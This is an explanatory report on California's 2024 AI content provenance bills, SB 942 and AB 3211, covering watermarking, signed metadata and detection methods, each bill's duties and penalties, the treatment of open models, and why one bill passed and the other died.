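# California's 2024 content provenance bills: SB 942 and AB 3211

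## What problem were the two bills meant to solve, and how can AI-made content be marked?

In 2024 the California legislature considered two bills meant to help people tell AI-generated images, video and audio from real recordings. Senator Josh Becker's SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act, puts duties on the companies behind widely used generative AI systems. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on September 19, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 942* (2024). Assemblymember Buffy Wicks's AB 3211 also covered camera makers and online platforms, but it never reached a vote of the full Senate. According to CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024), it went on August 31 to the inactive file, a list of bills set aside without a vote, which die if they are still there when the two-year session ends.

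A California bill begins in its author's house, the Senate for an SB and the Assembly for an AB. It must pass one or more committees there and then a vote of the whole house, called a floor vote. The other house repeats the process, and once both agree on a text, the governor can sign or veto it. SB 942 passed the Senate floor 32 to 1 on May 21, 2024, and LegiScan's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) lists two Assembly committee votes in its favor over the next six weeks. Committee staff write a public analysis of a bill before its hearing, and most of what follows about lawmakers' reasons comes from those analyses.

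### The harms lawmakers cited

Faked photographs are nearly as old as photography, but a good one used to take skill and time. Generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video after training on large amounts of existing material, removed most of the need for either. In April 2024, *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of AB 3211, warned that false but real-looking content "threatens to flood" social media. By June 2026, the same committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) treated this as having already happened.

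The committee's political example was a robocall. In late January 2024, between 5,000 and 20,000 New Hampshire residents got a phone call in an imitation of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the state's primary and to save their vote for November. How many stayed home because of it was unclear. (The California Senate Judiciary Committee, in *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), dated the calls to February, but the CNN story in its own footnote ran on January 22.)

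As an example of fraud, the committee cited a multinational company in Hong Kong that lost $25.6 million. Scammers used public footage to create a fake version of its chief financial officer, which they used to order money transfers during a video conference. Everyone on the call was fake except the person they deceived.

By April 2024, a third school in Southern California was dealing with allegations of manipulated images of its students. In one of the region's cases, superintendent Michael Bregy counted sixteen eighth-grade victims and five eighth-graders who were "egregiously involved". The usual method, according to the Senate committee, was to combine a real picture of a girl with a fake nude body, which could be done on a cellphone.

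The Senate committee also warned that once people know any recording might be fake, someone caught on a real one can dismiss it as AI-made. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this the "liar's dividend". Labels on fakes do little to prevent it, since the person can say that plenty of fakes carry no label. A way to show that a recording is genuine would help, which is probably the best argument for including camera makers in AB 3211. However, in *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a Brookings Institution guide on which the Senate analyses draw heavily, Srinivasan (2024) thought it "not obvious" that detection tools address the problem in practice.

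Marking AI-made content fits the three cases only loosely. Someone who answers a phone call doesn't see a label on a social network, people on a live video call don't stop to run a file through a checking tool, and a sexual deepfake of a classmate does harm even when the whole school knows it is fake. Marking fits better when a file circulates and people argue about where it came from. The Assembly committee also cited an example of this, fake audio of a candidate seeming to boast of rigging the vote, which went viral days before Slovakia's 2023 election. Srinivasan reports that some scholars think distribution is the bottleneck even for disinformation, because tools for faking pictures have existed for decades, but responds that generative AI still makes it much easier to produce fakes in bulk.

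### Four ways to identify AI-made content

People often use "watermarking" for every technique for identifying AI-made content. In *AI Watermarking*, Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 bills and laws from the United States and the European Union, including AB 3211, and found that they used terms inconsistently. The Senate committee, following Srinivasan, distinguished four methods, each of which supports a different conclusion.

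A **watermark** is a marker embedded in the content itself. It can be visible, like the row of colored squares that OpenAI's DALL-E put in the corner of its images, or imperceptible. To make an imperceptible watermark, a program called an encoder alters the pixels or sound too slightly for people to notice, and a decoder later recovers the pattern. Google's SynthID does this with two machine-learning models, one to embed the mark and one to find it.

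A mark in text has to go into the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. A language model picks each next word partly at random from several plausible candidates. The developer can bias this choice with a secret rule that favors some candidates over others, depending on the words just before. If the rule favors half the vocabulary at each step, an ordinary passage of 200 words would contain about 100 favored words. A passage with 140 or more would occur by chance less than once in ten million passages, so the developer can be fairly sure that its own model wrote it.

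A text watermark needs a passage long enough, and wording flexible enough, to hide a pattern. Srinivasan notes that there are many ways to write a children's story but only one correct way to reproduce the Declaration of Independence, which leaves nowhere to hide a pattern. The Assembly committee made a similar point about length. If the watermark consists of using the word "banana" ten times, nobody will notice it in a document of tens of thousands of words, but it will be obvious in a 100-word snippet. The final version of SB 942 does not require text to be marked.

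Finding a company's mark in content is good evidence that the company's model made or altered it, but the absence of that mark shows very little. The content may come from a person, another company's model, or a model that adds no mark. Users of openly downloadable models can also sometimes turn off the marking by deleting a few lines of code.

**Signed metadata.** Metadata is descriptive data stored with a file, such as the tool that made it and the time. On its own it is weak evidence, because anyone can edit it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe and Microsoft, publishes a standard for signing it, and people use the same initials for the standard. Its unit is what *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a manifest, a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use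 of AI. (SB 942 uses "manifest disclosure" for something unrelated, a label that people can see.)

In outline, the camera, editing program or AI system that signs a file first records what it did. It then computes a hash, a short string derived from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. It signs the hash and the record with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate from a trusted authority ties that key to a named company or person. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera with this built in.

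A valid signature shows who vouched for the statements and that nobody has altered the file or the statements since, but not that the statements are true. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey of these techniques by the US standards agency, compares the signature to a notary's stamp. A picture can also mislead even when its recorded origin is accurate, since a staged scene photographed with a signing camera would pass every check. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) distinguishes provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which concerns whether the content truthfully represents real events. If the metadata is missing, the checker learns nothing.

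*Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) favors combining watermarks with metadata. The watermark carries an identification number, which someone who finds a file without its metadata can use to look up the signed original record. Young and colleagues work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA, so they are hardly neutral about the standard, but the reasoning is sound because metadata holds more information and a watermark is harder to lose. People can still lose, remove or forge either kind of mark, and they can add forged marks to real recordings.

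**A database of outputs.** A provider can keep a copy of everything its system generates and compare a suspect file with those copies. A match is strong evidence that the file came from that system, even if the file carries no mark. But the provider would have to store every user's output indefinitely, which raises privacy concerns. *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research (Zhao, Gunn and colleagues, 2024), adds that the record could expose people's private exchanges with an AI model. The method also doesn't work for models that people download and run on their own machines, because the developer never sees the output.

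The Assembly committee suggested storing cryptographic hashes instead of the content, which would ease the privacy problem. But any edit to a file completely changes its cryptographic hash, so the database could be used to identify exact copies but not cropped ones. Perceptual hashes are similar for files that look alike, so they can also match cropped copies, though with less certainty.

**Detectors.** The last method needs no cooperation from whoever made the content. A detector is a program, usually a machine-learning model trained on human-made and AI-made examples, that uses statistical patterns to estimate whether a new item is AI-made. It can in principle work on the output of any model, marked or not, but it gives only a probability, which is often unreliable. OpenAI withdrew its own detector for AI-written text because of its low accuracy. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy told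 both committees that a popular tool had rated sections of the US Constitution as probably AI-generated, and it expected such tools to wrongly flag the work of people who write English as a second language.

Detectors for faked faces and voices did better. Srinivasan cites two that were 95 and 96 percent accurate as of early 2024. At 95 percent accuracy, a platform that screens a million uploads would still misclassify 50,000. Detectors also tend to become less accurate over time because better generators leave fewer traces, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a detector trained on older models does worse on newer ones.

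A provider can recognize its own output more reliably than a general detector can because it knows the exact pattern it embedded. It can test for that pattern and calculate the odds of a false alarm. If its system runs only online, it can also keep records. The maker of a general detector has neither the pattern nor the records, and has to work from side effects that differ from model to model. *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), the same Assembly committee's analysis of SB 942, replied to Oakland Privacy that the bill only requires each provider to offer a tool that identifies that provider's own content. A negative result from such a tool means only that the content is not from that provider. Someone with a suspicious video would have to try every provider's tool, and if all the results were negative, would still not know whether the video was real.

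### Existing models and the three-step plan

Some of the largest providers had already promised to do part of this. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to develop watermarking, provenance data or both for audio and visual content from their new public systems, along with tools for checking whether a given system had made a given item. The mark was to identify the service or model but did not have to identify the user. The commitment excluded text, as well as audio and visual content that nobody would mistake for reality. SB 942 makes much the same core requirements legally binding, although the Senate Judiciary Committee traced the bill to a different source, the federal AI Labeling Act that Senators Schatz and Kennedy introduced in 2023.

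The European Union had gone further with its AI Act, which the European Parliament approved in March 2024. The Act requires providers to mark the output of generative systems in a machine-readable form, and people who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. It does not require a particular technique. Its explanatory text mentions watermarks, metadata, cryptographic methods, logging and fingerprints, and says the marks should be reliable and robust "as far as this is technically feasible". The Act exempts tools that only assist with standard editing from the marking requirement.

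The Assembly privacy committee's own plan was wider than either, and it had three steps:

1. Providers of generative AI mark everything their systems produce as artificial.
2. Makers of cameras and other recording devices mark what those devices capture as real.
3. Online platforms show the marks to their users.

With the first step alone, viewers can't tell whether content without a mark is real. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that if people can strip metadata from a fake, the only way to deter them is to treat missing metadata as suspicious, which is fair only if real content carries metadata too. The second step is meant to meet that condition. The third is needed because most people will never upload a picture to a checking tool, so a mark will help them only if it appears next to the picture.

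The committee acknowledged technical and legal hurdles at every step but saw "no real alternative", since nobody could build a detector that identifies AI content perfectly. That is a fair argument for marking, but it does not show that the plan is feasible. Developers abroad and users of open models can avoid the first step, and Srinivasan thought the realistic goal was to mark most AI content from popular models and accept that determined people would get around it. The second step raises privacy concerns because a photograph's metadata can reveal who took it, when and where, so AB 3211 had camera makers offer the marks as an option. But if many people decline, many real photographs will stay unmarked, and a missing mark will again be no evidence that an image is AI-made.

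According to the committee, Becker's SB 942 took the first step and Wicks's AB 3211 attempted all three. It also said that SB 942 set a minimum and let providers choose the technique, while AB 3211 specifically required watermarks and was "far more prescriptive" throughout.

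## What did each bill require?

As Newsom signed it (Chapter 291 of the state's 2024 laws), SB 942 defined a covered provider as a person or company that "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than one million monthly visitors or users. These users did not have to be Californians. The definition did not specify a period for counting them, so it was unclear whether a single month above one million would be enough. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an engineer's commentary on the 2026 amendments, estimated that the threshold covered perhaps a dozen companies. Those amendments removed the threshold and changed several of the duties described below.

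The duties applied to images, video, audio and combinations of these, but not to text, so a chatbot that writes essays and draws pictures would have to mark only the pictures. The Assembly privacy committee explained that putting disclosures into text was not yet feasible at scale. The Legislature also exempted products that offer exclusively video games, television, streaming, films or interactive experiences, as long as users don't generate the content. The committee's 2026 analysis traced this exemption to concerns from the video game industry.

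### SB 942's four duties

A covered provider had to offer a free AI detection tool for assessing whether the provider's own system had created or altered a piece of content. The tool had to accept an uploaded file or a link. It also needed a programming interface, so that a newsroom, for example, could check pictures from its own software without visiting the provider's website. The provider had to collect feedback on how well the tool worked and use any relevant feedback when trying to improve it.

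The tool had to be open to the public, but the provider could limit access in response to "demonstrable risks" to the security or integrity of its system. This exception is reasonable because someone with unlimited access to a detector can keep making small edits to an image and checking the result until the detector no longer recognizes it.

SB 942's privacy rules protected both the person who made the content and the person checking it. To protect the maker, the tool had to withhold any personal provenance data it found, though it had to show any system provenance data. Personal provenance data contains personal information, or unique details of a device or service that someone could reasonably trace to a user. System provenance data is information that nobody could reasonably trace to a particular user, and it concerns either the type of device or service that produced the content or the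 content's authenticity.

The provider could not collect or keep personal information from people who used the tool, except the contact details of those who gave feedback and agreed to be contacted. It could keep uploaded content only as long as it needed to comply with the tool requirements. Those requirements included improving the tool, so a provider could perhaps justify keeping an image that the tool had misjudged, but not any personal provenance data in it.

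SB 942 also required providers to offer users a manifest disclosure, a visible or audible label identifying the content as AI-generated. The label had to be clear, conspicuous, suited to the medium and understandable to a reasonable person. It also had to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as was technically feasible. But including it was optional, so a user who wanted to deceive people could leave it out.

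The latent disclosure was therefore much more important, as the Assembly committee also thought. Users had no say in it. The provider had to put it in every image, video or audio clip that its system created, and it had to convey four things:

- the provider's name
- the name and version number of the AI system
- the time and date when the system created or altered the content
- a unique identifier

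The provider had to convey these four items only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable", and could do so through a link to a permanent website. The committee explained that all four might not fit in a small or low-resolution image, but a short link could be repeated many times across the image so that some copies would survive cropping. The disclosure had to be detectable by the provider's own detection tool, consistent with widely accepted industry standards, and as hard to remove as the visible label.

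SB 942 did not specify a technique for marking content, but a provider that relied only on easily removed metadata would have had to argue that no more durable method was feasible.

SB 942 was unclear about whether content edited with AI needed a latent disclosure. The visible label and the detection tool covered content that the system had "created or altered", but the latent disclosure was mandatory only for content "created by" it. If someone used AI to add a gun to a real photograph of a protester, the provider could argue that the result needed no latent disclosure. That argument had a weakness, because the disclosure had to name the system that "created or altered the content". In 2026 the Legislature extended the duty to altered content, except for minor changes such as cropping (CalMatters, 2026).

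Finally, a covered provider that licensed its system to another company had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system's ability to add latent disclosures. If the provider learned that a licensee had removed this ability, it had to revoke the license within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. Earlier drafts set the deadline at 72 hours, according to CalMatters' *SB 942* (2024).

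### One image, from creation to checking

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a collapsed bridge, to convince people that the collapse happened. Under SB 942 as signed, OpenAI would have to offer to put a visible label on the picture, but the user declines.

OpenAI would still have to add the latent disclosure. In practice, it uses both signed C2PA metadata and a SynthID watermark in the pixels, as OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes.

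The user posts the picture on a local forum. A suspicious reader saves it and uploads it to OpenAI's public verification page, which OpenAI says checks for a SynthID watermark or trusted C2PA metadata associated with its tools. If the metadata is intact, SB 942 would require the page to report that OpenAI's system made the picture, along with details such as the system's version and the time of creation. If the forum stripped the metadata, the page might still find the watermark and identify the picture as OpenAI's, but it could give the other details only if the watermark led to a record of them.

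The tool would have to withhold the name or account number of the user who made the picture, even if the file contained it. This would protect people who use AI for ordinary purposes, but it would also prevent a student who finds a sexual deepfake of herself from using the tool to identify the classmate responsible.

SB 942 did not specify what the unique identifier should identify. If it is a random number assigned to the picture, and OpenAI keeps no record linking it to an account, the tool can show it. If OpenAI's records link it to an account, it looks like personal provenance data, which the tool must withhold. A provider would therefore have to know whether its records link the identifier to an account before deciding whether its tool should display it.

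Now suppose the picture came from Google's Gemini. In iGeeksBlog's *I tested OpenAI’s image verification tool with ChatGPT and Gemini images*, a reviewer uploaded two ChatGPT images and a Gemini portrait to OpenAI's tool, which verified only the ChatGPT images. The test illustrates the limitation, but three images are too few to measure the tool's accuracy. The reader with the bridge picture would have to try Google's tool next.

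SB 942 required a provider's detection tool to output "any" system provenance data it detected, and did not limit this to the provider's own data. C2PA is a shared standard, so another provider's tool that read Google's C2PA metadata in an uploaded file would arguably have had to display it. A provider could avoid the question by building a tool that checks only for its own marks.

### How officials could enforce SB 942

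Under SB 942, the Attorney General, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue a covered provider for $5,000 per violation and recover legal costs if they won. Each day of noncompliance counted as a separate violation, so a provider that failed to offer a detection tool for 30 days would owe $150,000. A person deceived by an unmarked fake could not sue under the bill.

That is a small sum for the largest AI companies, perhaps less than the cost of building and running the tool. But the total could be far higher if a court counted each unmarked image as a violation. At $5,000 each, 10,000 images would cost $50 million. SB 942 did not rule out this reading, although its daily rule fits better with counting a continuing failure as one violation per day.

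If a licensee kept using a system after losing its license, officials could ask a court to order it to stop and to pay their legal fees, but SB 942's $5,000 penalty did not apply.

Nor did SB 942 punish people for removing a mark or posting a fake. All its duties fell on providers and their licensees.

### AB 3211 in its last version

The Senate last amended AB 3211 on August 23, 2024, eight days before the bill went to the inactive file. The California Legislature's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024) shows the final changes, and *California AB 3211 (Digital Content Provenance Standards)* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, gives the resulting text. The final version was very different from earlier ones and would have taken effect on July 1, 2026, six months after SB 942's original start date of January 1, 2026.

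AB 3211 set no user threshold for AI providers. It covered any organization or individual that produced or substantially modified a generative AI system that California residents could use, even for free. The main duties applied if the system could make content that a reasonable person would mistake for real people, places, objects or events, so they would not apply to a program that could draw only obvious cartoons.

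AB 3211 required these providers to attach provenance data to images, video and audio that their systems produced or significantly modified. It ranked what the data should convey: first that the content was synthetic, then the provider's name, and then, where feasible, the time and date, followed by which parts were synthetic. The ranking would have helped when a technique had room for only one or two items. SB 942 did not rank its items or require a plain statement that the content was AI-made, although the name of an AI system would usually imply it.

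AB 3211 also required providers to offer a detection tool or let people use someone else's. Where feasible, the tool had to let a user assess whether "a generative AI system" had made or altered the content. This was broader than SB 942, which required a provider's tool to recognize only that provider's own output. AB 3211's tool had to output any provenance data it found, and the bill had no counterpart to SB 942's rules on withholding personal data and deleting uploads.

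AB 3211 went further than SB 942 on testing. Before releasing a new marking method to a general audience, a provider had to try to break it, following NIST guidelines, or rely on tests by the company that supplied the method. The tests had to cover both removal and forgery of the marks. In the Assembly committee's example of forgery, someone feeds a real photograph into an AI system and gets it back unchanged except for a watermark that labels it as fake. Providers had to send full test reports to the state's Department of Technology within 90 days. Universities could ask for a report or summary, but the provider could refuse if sharing it would weaken the marks.

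AB 3211 would also have banned software and online services whose primary purpose was to remove provenance data from synthetic content in a way likely to deceive consumers. General image editors would have stayed legal, even though people can use them to remove that data.

Hosting platforms, the websites that make generative AI systems available, could offer a system only if it let its provider attach provenance data. This rule mattered most for openly downloadable models.

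**Recording-device makers.** New devices sold in California had to let users attach hard-to-remove provenance data to their recordings. A device had to tell people about this setting the first time they recorded with it, and show when it was adding the data. Location and other identifying details had to be off by default. For devices made before July 2026 and bought in California, manufacturers had to offer a software update where this was feasible and secure. The bill did not define "recording device", so it might have covered baby monitors and video doorbells as well as cameras and phones.

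**Large online platforms** were social networks, video-sharing and messaging services, advertising networks and search engines with at least two million unique monthly users in California. They had to label synthetic content that carried readable provenance data and let users click or tap the label for details. From July 2026, they also had to publish yearly reports on how they moderated deceptive synthetic content.

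Platforms had to label an upload as having "unknown provenance" if they could not detect any provenance data in it. People tend to ignore warnings that appear on nearly every post, and at first this one would have appeared on almost everything, including old photographs, pictures from cameras with provenance marking switched off, and fakes whose marks someone had removed.

Under AB 3211, the Department of Technology could impose penalties of up to $100,000 for each intentional or grossly negligent violation and up to $25,000 for any other. SB 942's maximum was only $5,000, but it counted each day as a separate violation, which AB 3211 did not. A continuing violation of SB 942 would therefore reach $25,000 in five days and $100,000 in twenty. Under both bills, the total depended heavily on what counted as one violation. If each unlabeled post counted under AB 3211, a platform that carelessly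 missed 1,000 posts could owe up to $25 million.

### How the bills compare

| | SB 942 as signed | AB 3211, August 23 version |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Providers with over one million monthly visitors or users, and their licensees | AI providers of any size, hosting platforms, device makers, large online platforms and sellers of mark-removal tools |
| Media | Images, video, audio | Images, video, audio |
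| Method prescribed | None named | Choice of watermarks, metadata or fingerprints |
| Platforms | No duties | Label content and report yearly |
| Devices | No duties | Offer provenance data as an option |
| Open models | License must preserve marking; revocation within 96 hours | Providers must mark output; hosts can't offer systems that don't allow marking |
| Penalty | $5,000 per violation, each day separate | Up to $100,000 if intentional or grossly negligent, otherwise up to $25,000 |

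In June 2024, the Assembly committee judged that SB 942 set a "floor" while AB 3211 was "far more prescriptive". One of its reasons no longer held by August, because the final AB 3211 let providers use metadata or a fingerprint (a value computed from the content that links a file to a separate record of its origin) instead of a watermark. The judgment still seems right overall, because AB 3211 regulated several more industries and specified how AI companies had to test their marks and report the results. But SB 942 was stricter in places. Its marks had to be "extraordinarily difficult" to remove where feasible, while AB 3211 required only "difficult", and only SB 942 protected the privacy of people who used the detection tool.

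### Openly downloadable models

Both bills were hard to apply to AI models that anyone can download. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), users can run the model on their own computers and delete the step that marks its output. The Build points out that users can also train the model further to remove a watermark it has learned to add.

SB 942's threshold was hard to apply to models that people run privately, because a developer can count visitors to a website but has no reliable way of knowing how many people are running copies of a model. If the developer did count as a covered provider, the licensing rule applied. The Assembly committee had considered requiring marks that nobody could remove, but thought this incompatible with open-source software, which people must be free to alter. It chose the license term as a "relatively light touch", and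 acknowledged that this was "not a physical limitation".

A license term is weaker than a technical safeguard because it does not stop anyone from making unmarked content. The provider can enforce it only after a violation, and only if it learns of the violation and can identify the licensee. SB 942 did not require providers to look for violations, and an anonymous user making fakes at home would be hard to find. Revoking the license also does not disable the copy on the user's computer. The term has more effect on established companies, which could lose customers and reputation and which officials can take to court.

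Whether developers can revoke open-source licenses is also disputed. In 2026 Hugging Face, Mozilla, Black Forest Labs and GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site for sharing code, objected to the Legislature's proposed new version of the revocation rule. They argued that open-source licenses are perpetual and irrevocable by design, so that people can build on shared code without fear of losing the right to use it.

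Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, disagreed on behalf of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software. He replied that permissive licenses such as MIT let a distributor add its own terms, including the one California wanted. The GPL, which requires people who distribute modified versions to share them under the same license, already ends for anyone who breaks its conditions. Kühn also argued that the widely used AI systems in question are not open source anyway.

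Kühn seems right that a developer could write a license that complies with SB 942. But people who build on the model would then risk losing their permission, which is the uncertainty GitHub wanted to avoid. The Build largely agrees with Kühn about the licenses, but doubts that one developer ending a license can stop a whole chain of later recipients from sharing copies. The final 2026 amendment lets providers notify the licensee instead of ending the license.

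AB 3211 had no equivalent license rule and relied instead on developers and the sites that host their models. Because the bill had no user threshold, a hobbyist who substantially modified an image model and published the result could become a provider, with the same duties as a large company to mark output and test the marks. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* warned that an earlier version, which banned websites from hosting AI systems without a watermarking feature, could seriously hamper the development of open models.

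The final rule for hosting sites was less strict. A system had to allow its provider to attach provenance data "to the greatest extent possible", and the host could meet the requirement by making another company's marking technology available. Regulating hosting sites makes sense because there are far fewer of them than users. But the rule required only that a system be able to add marks, so a model would probably have passed even if users could easily delete its marking step.

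## Why did SB 942 pass and AB 3211 fail, and what part did the SB 1047 fight play?

SB 942 became law after lawmakers removed several of its most demanding parts and the main technology trade groups dropped their opposition. Wicks also made large concessions on AB 3211, but many came in the last ten days of the session, and the Senate still listed the same trade groups as opponents that week.

### How SB 942 became narrower

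The version of SB 942 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee heard in April 2024 covered text as well as images, video and audio. It would have required providers to give AI-generated text, images and video a visible label that viewers could not avoid. Providers would also have had to register with the state's Department of Technology, which would have published a list of them with links to their detection tools.

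The final version of SB 942 had no registry, did not cover text, and made the visible label optional. The optional label was probably the largest concession, since someone making a fake could leave the label off.

The registry would at least have helped people find the detection tools. Techdirt's *California AI Bill Tells GenAI Startups To Nerd Harder*, a hostile commentary, asked whether there would be 5, 15 or 50 such tools.

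The final bill was tougher than the April version in one way, because it let city attorneys and county counsels sue as well as the Attorney General. The $5,000 penalty stayed the same.

No group had registered support for SB 942 with the Senate committee, and a coalition of four business groups opposed it. The coalition explained its position to the Assembly on June 11 in a letter, TechNet's *SB 942 (Becker)* (2024), which the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and NetChoice also signed. TechNet and NetChoice are trade associations of technology companies.

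The groups argued that the technology was not ready. Watermarking for text was "in its infancy", and researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every available watermarking method and added fake watermarks to images. The groups also wanted a federal standard, since President Biden had already told the Commerce Department to study ways of authenticating and labeling content. Until watermarking improved, they preferred rules that only required companies to tell consumers when content was AI-generated.

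The letter also criticized SB 942's "standards for large online platforms", but neither the April version of the bill nor the final one contained any. Nearly the same paragraph appears in the coalition's case against AB 3211, which did regulate platforms, so the groups probably copied it from one letter to the other. They admitted that their members were still reviewing the bill.

On August 24 the four groups withdrew their opposition. In a second letter, Hoffman, Daylami and colleagues (2024) told Becker that SB 942 still set "ambitious standards" requiring significant investment, but that the amendments and the later start date had eased their concerns. Techdirt had complained that a January 2025 start date would leave some startups four months to prepare. The final version moved the start date to January 2026.

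The Assembly passed SB 942 by 73 to 0 on August 28. The Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day, with far more than the 21 votes needed. LegiScan lists the Senate vote as 34 to 2 in the bill's history and 35 to 2 in its table of roll calls.

### AB 3211's early terms and the first concessions

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that proposes and promotes it. AB 3211's sponsor was the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy (CITED), a project of the advocacy group California Common Cause. CITED said it had drawn on advice from European regulators who worked on the EU's AI Act.

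The March version banned distributing open-source AI systems if users could remove the watermarking function. Since users can alter any open-source system, the Assembly privacy committee concluded that the rule would effectively ban releasing such systems in California. It expected the ban to hurt Meta's Llama 2, a Californian model, while Mistral, a French competitor, stayed on the market elsewhere. It also warned that many small businesses build on such models because they can't afford to train their own.

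In April, Wicks agreed to remove the ban and a rule requiring platforms to disable the accounts of people who posted AI-made content without saying so. But the new text still barred websites from offering downloadable systems that did not add watermarks, which included most existing open models.

The April changes also kept the maximum fine at $1 million or 5 percent of the violator's annual global revenue, whichever was greater. The committee calculated that Meta, with revenue of $134 billion in 2023, could have owed $6.7 billion for a single violation.

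The Assembly nevertheless passed the bill 62 to 0 on May 22, with 18 members not voting. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy in his newsletter, TheZvi, took this as a sign that such votes mean little. He suggested that a few committee chairs can stop a bill, while most members vote for almost anything and rely on Newsom to veto the bad ones. That is a guess, but it would explain why no member voted against a potential fine of billions of dollars.

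AB 3211 met more resistance in the Senate. The Senate Judiciary Committee passed it by 8 to 2 on June 18, after Wicks agreed to cut the maximum fine to $50,000, or $500,000 for intentional or grossly negligent violations. She also agreed to postpone all of the bill's requirements until July 2026. They would otherwise have taken effect in February 2025 for AI providers and March 2025 for platforms.

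TechNet, NetChoice and their allies made much the same technical objections as they had to SB 942. They also said no program could watermark text, although the committee pointed out that Google had announced one the month before. A stronger objection, about platforms, was that a company can mark what its own AI tools produce but cannot reliably detect content made with another company's tools. In April they had also warned about label fatigue.

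Oakland Privacy told the Assembly committee in April that it would support AB 3211 if Wicks amended it, but by June it opposed the bill. It thought the bill was too broad and wanted Wicks to focus on especially harmful content and use language that did not favor one technology.

Wicks replied that "no system is perfect" but that watermarks, testing and required disclosures would together make deception much harder. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that determined people can remove marks, but not to the complaint about platforms, because a company can't comply with a duty to detect something it has no means of detecting.

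### What the critics attacked, and what the August amendments fixed

In the summer, people who follow AI policy closely criticized the bill. Dean Ball, an analyst at the generally pro-market Mercatus Center, published his criticism in Hyperdimensional's *California's Other Big AI Bill* and in a shorter version for Understanding AI.

Besides the rule for hosting websites, Ball objected to a public database in which providers would store a fingerprint of every potentially deceptive item their systems made. Developers of open models had no way to do this. He also criticized a rule that chatbots get the user's consent at the start of every conversation, which he compared to Europe's cookie notices.

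Ball objected to the phrase "maximally indelible", which required watermarks to be as hard to remove as possible, whatever the drawbacks. He asked whether every company would have to switch if the industry settled on one method by July 2026 and someone invented a stronger one in January 2027. He also noted that the bill had no size threshold, so a graduate student with a small model for predicting DNA sequences would have had to watermark its output.

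Wicks's amendments of August 22 and 23 met most of these objections. The final text of AB 3211 did not require a fingerprint database, had no consent rule for chatbots and did not cover text. It replaced "maximally indelible" with "difficult to remove" and let providers take content quality and accepted industry standards into account. It now covered only realistic content, which excluded the DNA model, but it still had no size threshold for AI providers.

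Mowshowitz called AB 3211 a "stunningly terrible bill". He argued that it would ban essentially every existing system, because providers could keep offering older systems without watermarks only if they built a decoder that was 99 percent accurate. He also thought the 24-hour deadline for reporting flaws was far too short.

Both of these terms were out of date. The California Legislature's June 10 version had already removed the decoder clause and extended the deadline to 96 hours, and Mowshowitz wrote later than that, since he quotes Ball's article. However, removing the clause did not resolve his objection. The clause exempted some older systems, so removing it left their providers with one fewer option. Even under the earlier version, though, a company that ran its system online could have complied by adding watermarks. The difficulty was with text and with models that people had already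 downloaded. After the August amendments excluded text and removed the reporting deadline, Mowshowitz was much less alarmed but still opposed the bill.

### Late support from technology companies

The August amendments also coincided with new support. Reuters' *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content* (2024) first reported OpenAI's letter to Wicks on August 26. THE Journal's *California AI Watermarking Bill Supported by OpenAI* (2024) reported the next day that Microsoft and Adobe had also expressed support.

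The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024) lists the bill's supporters as of August 25. The new names since the June list are OpenAI, Adobe, Digimarc and Steg.AI. The last two sell watermarking technology, so they had an interest in the bill. Microsoft is not on the list, perhaps because its letter came later.

The companies' support for AB 3211 in August was not necessarily a reversal, though some accounts treat it as one. The industry letter that called the bill "unworkable" earlier in the year came from BSA, a software trade group, and not from the companies themselves. Kobie's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* explains that BSA's members include Microsoft, OpenAI and Adobe, and that one of its main complaints was about the tight deadlines for reporting failed watermarks. The final bill had no such deadlines, so a company could have agreed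 with BSA in the spring and still supported the bill in August.

### How AB 3211 ended

By August 26, AB 3211 was ready for a vote of the full Senate. LegiPlex's history of the bill has a single entry for August 31, the last day for passing bills: "Ordered to inactive file at the request of Senator Gonzalez." The full Senate never voted on the bill, and it died when the session ended.

The entry gives no reason for the request. It is also little evidence of Lena Gonzalez's own view, because she was the majority floor leader (California Senate, 2024) and managing the list of bills was part of her job. LegiPlex histories show that she made the same request for at least two other bills that day. Any explanation of why AB 3211 was among them is therefore conjecture.

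**Remaining opposition** seems the most likely explanation for AB 3211's failure. TechNet, NetChoice, the Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association became neutral on SB 942 on August 24, but the Senate's August 25 list still showed all four opposing AB 3211, along with Oakland Privacy. The list may not fully reflect the amendments of the previous three days, and the packet repeats a June argument about detecting other companies' content that those amendments had largely resolved. But the final bill still required platforms to apply "unknown provenance" labels. However, three Senate committees had already passed the bill over these groups' objections, and only Republicans voted no.

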